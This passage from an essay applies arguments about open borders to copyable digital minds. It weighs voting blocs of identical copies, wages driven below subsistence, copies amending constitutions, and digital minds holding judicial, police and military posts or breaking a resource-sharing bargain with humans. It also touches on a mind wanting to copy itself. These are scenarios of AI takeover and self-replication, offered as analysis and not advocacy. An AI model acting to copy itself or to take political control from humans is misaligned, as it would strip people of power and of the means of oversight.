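A permanent limit can still be an exception in one sense. A theatre's fire certificate limits the size of the audience every night, yet nobody infers that the public has no right to see plays. The limit depends on the danger from fire, so an owner who adds exits may sell more tickets. A state that relied on Carens's proviso would likewise have to raise its limit whenever it found a way to cope with more newcomers. It would also have to keep producing evidence that the limit was necessary, which governments rarely do for their immigration quotas.

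But a state with a permanent limit on numbers no longer has open borders as most people understand the term. The proviso is a safeguard that Carens expects to exclude far fewer human migrants than present laws do, but it could become the main rule on entry for copies.

### Voting Marvin

Huemer considers whether bad voting could be harmful enough to justify exclusion. In a variation on his story, Marvin will probably join a gang of hooligans in the marketplace and encourage them to rob people. Huemer grants that Sam may then be justified in keeping Marvin out, but denies that this justifies excluding immigrants who would vote for unjust policies.

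Huemer imagines that your neighbour has deeply misguided political views, and that you can keep him from voting only by hiring thugs to beat him up every four years. Huemer thinks this would plainly be wrong, because the beating is certain, whereas a single vote has roughly one chance in ten million of deciding an American presidential election. Being shut out of a safe country for life can be even worse than the beatings, so he concludes that exclusion is also disproportionate. He adds that larger numbers make no difference, because excluding a million people does a million times as much harm as excluding one, while their votes do at most a million times the expected harm of one vote.

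The claim about votes is wrong when the election would not otherwise be close. Suppose the better policy's margin of victory is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 million votes and a standard deviation of 2 million. One extra vote against it then has less than one chance in a trillion of changing the result. But 10 million extra votes against it have about an even chance, which is more than 60,000 times what Huemer's method of multiplying the chance for one vote by the number of votes would give.

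Human immigrants seldom all vote the same way. If 10 million of them split 60 to 40 against the policy, they reduce its margin by only 2 million votes and have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of defeating it. Ten million copies of one template could all vote against it and reduce the margin by the full 10 million.

This does not show that a state may exclude 10 million existing instances, since each may lose a great deal. But a ban on making new copies harms no one, except perhaps a mind that wants to copy itself.

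Huemer also says that a state worried about bad votes can let people in without giving them the vote. The United States already had over 13 million permanent residents who could not vote, and he thinks excluding them from the country would have been worse than denying them the vote. Even readers who accept a large class of voteless residents may doubt that the arrangement would last. Naik's *Keyhole solutions* reports the worry that politicians would be tempted to offer migrants citizenship in return for their support. The temptation would be greater with digital minds, because a party that gave the vote to 50 million grateful copies of one mind might never lose another election.

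### Open borders without a forecast

Naik has also sketched a case for open borders that is "radically agnostic" about how many people would move. His main argument, like Huemer's, is that people have a right to migrate regardless of how many would use it. That right therefore covers existing instances of a digital mind but doesn't give anyone a right to make more.

He also argues that open borders would be worthwhile even on the lowest estimate of how many people would come. That may be true, but the harm could still outgrow the benefit if a thousand times as many came. He suggests treating open borders as a distant goal, which makes forecasts of the final number less urgent. This is sensible for human migration, since the next reform is likely to be small. A government deciding whether to allow unlimited copying would not have that reason to delay the forecast.

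Naik adds two economic arguments. One, like Caplan's, is that rising rents and falling wages may stop migration before it swamps a country. The other is that migration may continue until wages in poor and rich countries are close, perhaps until a typical migrant would gain only 50 per cent by moving. Nobody knows how many people would have to move before then, but Naik thinks we can be more confident that the outcome would be good.

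Wage convergence under open borders would be good because it would come largely from rising wages in poor countries. When workers leave a poor country, employers there may have to pay more, and some migrants come back to start businesses. Copying a digital worker doesn't take a worker away from anywhere, so it creates no such pressure to raise wages. If wages fell to the running costs of digital workers, they would converge on too little for any human to live on, such as $150 a year if each chip ran a hundred instances.

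### A billion immigrants

Nathan Smith, a contributor to Open Borders, thinks swamping probably will happen under open borders, and he supports them regardless. He once thought the American political system could absorb 150 to 200 million immigrants. He changed his mind when he studied the economic models behind the claim that open borders would double world output, and saw that they assume billions of people would move.

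Smith expects a United States with a billion immigrants to abandon several of its ideals as impractical, including equality of opportunity, the social safety net and one person, one vote. He assumes the government would extend the vote slowly enough for native-born Americans to remain a majority of voters. A large fraction of residents, probably most, would then have no vote. Many natives would live on rents, dividends and subsidies, some of them paid for by taxes on non-citizens. Some immigrants would work on large estates for wages so low that Americans would regard the work as a form of slave labour. If there were revolts, the state might teach weapons training in schools or conscript citizens into a national police force.

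Smith calls these forecasts so tentative that he is embarrassed to write them down. The Washington Examiner's *Open borders would produce dystopia, says open borders advocate* brought them to a wider audience. In *A Billion Immigrants*, Smith denies that the result would be a dystopia. He expects almost everyone, native and foreign, to have more of what makes life good, such as food, health and education. He compares the new order to the Roman Republic in about 200 BC, when a well-armed minority of citizens ruled a large subject population "fairly beneficently".

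His support for open borders does not depend on readers finding this attractive. He argues that governments do terrible things to people when they enforce borders, such as separating parents from their children, and must stop doing them even if the consequences are frightening. Within the limits of such duties, he wants policy to do as much as possible for human welfare, and he thinks open borders would do that too.

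Smith's natives prosper because they own the land and the shares, control elections and have the weapons. Humans outnumbered by digital minds might have none of these advantages. Owners of land or data centres could become very rich, but most people own little and live on their wages. Wages would fall for some of Smith's natives, but the immigrants competing with them also have to buy food, so wages can't stay for long below what a human needs to live. Digital workers don't need food, so their competition could keep wages below that level, and humans without property would come to depend on payments from the state.

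To secure those payments, humans might try to keep control of elections by denying most residents the vote, the kind of rule that Walzer called tyranny. They might also be unable to enforce it, because digital minds, unlike Rome's subjects, could think a thousand times faster than the citizens and run the power stations and the army's computers.

The utilitarian part of Smith's case gives humans even less protection. He says that Americans should care more about non-Americans than about Americans because there are more non-Americans. Digital minds might one day far outnumber humans, and each might also benefit more from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a simple utilitarian would then have to give everything to the digital minds and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Smith also has rules against violence, which would forbid anyone to seize a human's house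 but would not require anyone to feed a human who had no house and could not find work.

### If a nation dies

Suppose that most of Sudan eventually moves to the United States. Nationalists may say that the Sudanese nation is dying and that American identity is being diluted. In his Econlib post, Caplan replies that "nations dying" is "merely a metaphor", whereas people really do live and die in wretched poverty, and open borders would save them.

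This is persuasive about Sudan because the people who left are still alive and earn more than before. Caplan expects remittances and returning migrants to turn the old country into a place for tourists and pensioners, like Puerto Rico. A reader, Chris Stucchio, objected that the prosperity that attracts migrants might disappear along with the nation that produced it. Caplan's reply does not answer that objection, because a loss of prosperity would be as real as the poverty he wants to end.

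The same distinction applies to humans among digital minds. Suppose that eight billion humans live well but make up only 1 per cent of the population. Their small share alone need not make any of them worse off, and Caplan could fairly say that a percentage cannot suffer. Now suppose that digital workers have pushed wages below the price of food, and that humans without property go hungry. Those humans are in the wretched poverty that Caplan contrasts with metaphors, so by his own standard their hunger would count against the policy that caused it.

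Even humans who lived well would have most of their laws made by others, who might care more about cheap electricity than about farmland or quiet streets. Today, a minority that dislikes its position can sometimes move to a country where its members are the majority, but humans might have no such country left. Many minorities live contentedly under majorities they could never outvote, but most of them can support themselves, and their neighbours have some reason to want them to stay. Humans who had nothing to sell would depend on the goodwill of the majority, or on laws that the majority chose to keep.

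### Limits on what a majority may do

A constitution can protect a minority by putting some decisions beyond an ordinary vote. The law professor Ilya Somin, who defends free migration, looks to such limits. Under them, newcomers could become a majority without being able to confiscate incumbents' property or take away their rights. A country could also write a guaranteed income for humans into its constitution.

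This is a reasonable answer to the fear of human immigrants. They usually arrive over decades and support different parties, and judges and officials have time to teach the next generation to respect the constitution.

Requiring a larger majority would delay digital minds that can be copied only briefly. Suppose that amending a constitution takes two-thirds of the vote, all residents can vote, and digital minds vote together. Digital minds could then amend it once they outnumber humans two to one. If their number doubles every six months, they would reach that point six months after equalling the number of humans. If the requirement were three-quarters, it would take them nine and a half months. A waiting period before newcomers could vote would delay the amendment but not prevent it.

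Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Germany's Basic Law protects the principle of human dignity, among others, in this way. But judges have to interpret such a clause, and police and officials have to obey the judges. If digital minds do most of the work in the country, they may well hold those posts too.

A constitution's meaning can also change while its text stays the same, and Smith argues that this has happened repeatedly in the United States. In his account, the federal government had only limited powers until the 1930s, when Franklin Roosevelt bullied the Supreme Court into reading the constitution more loosely. This is a conservative view of American history, and many lawyers would say that the Court was right to let the federal government deal with a national economy. Either way, humans greatly weakened a limit that incumbents relied on, without an amendment and before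 there were any digital minds.

A digital majority might have reasons to keep the limits. Shulman and Bostrom note that wages could fall too low to support humans or obsolete digital minds. This year's most productive edition will soon be obsolete, so its instances might want a rule that protects residents who can no longer support themselves. Different kinds of digital mind might also fear one another, and so value rights that any of them could need. These reasons are weaker if operators delete old editions before they can vote, or if a majority can write a rule that protects obsolete software but not humans.

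### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that would protect humans with a very small share of the world's resources. They compare three ways of dividing those resources: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans.

Someone who cares only about total welfare would regard the third division as about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might regard it as more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world many orders of magnitude richer, so a tiny share of the wealth could give every human a very comfortable life.

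Both sides therefore have a reason to agree before they know who will win. Suppose that without an agreement one side will take everything and the other will get nothing, an outcome worth zero to the loser. If humans value the compromise at 90 per cent of a complete victory, they should accept it unless they are more than 90 per cent sure of winning. Those who favour digital minds should accept it unless they are more than 99.99 per cent sure. Shulman and Bostrom add that the compromise is a hedge against either side being wrong about whose interests matter most.

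The bargain depends on the growth that Shulman and Bostrom expect. World output is now a little over $100 trillion a year, and 0.01 per cent of $100 trillion is $10 billion, or about $1.20 a year for each of 8.2 billion people. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01 per cent of it matched today's output, which would take about 35 years even at 30 per cent a year. Humans would therefore need a guaranteed minimum as well as a percentage.

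Keeping the bargain is harder than making it, because once digital minds are firmly in control, they no longer need to insure themselves against losing. They would gain only another 0.01 per cent by breaking the agreement, so even a small risk of conflict might deter them. But that share could mean a great deal to the minds who received it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy 8.2 billion humans need could support 984 billion digital minds. If those minds already existed and faced deletion, someone would surely argue that humans had no right to so much.

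The agreement could also come to look unfair to the digital minds. Once there are more than 9,999 of them for each human, or about 82 trillion in total, each human receives more than the average digital mind. Below that ratio, each human receives less.

Shulman and Bostrom answer that most people already think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison is encouraging, but most voters have a personal reason to support the elderly, since they have elderly relatives or expect to grow old themselves, and white rhinos have fared badly while depending on human goodwill.

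Shulman and Bostrom think the agreement would be easier to defend if the digital minds endorsed it. But most of those minds would not exist while humans were still strong enough to bargain. Humans who cared about them would negotiate on their behalf, and minds created later might not feel bound by what those humans had signed.
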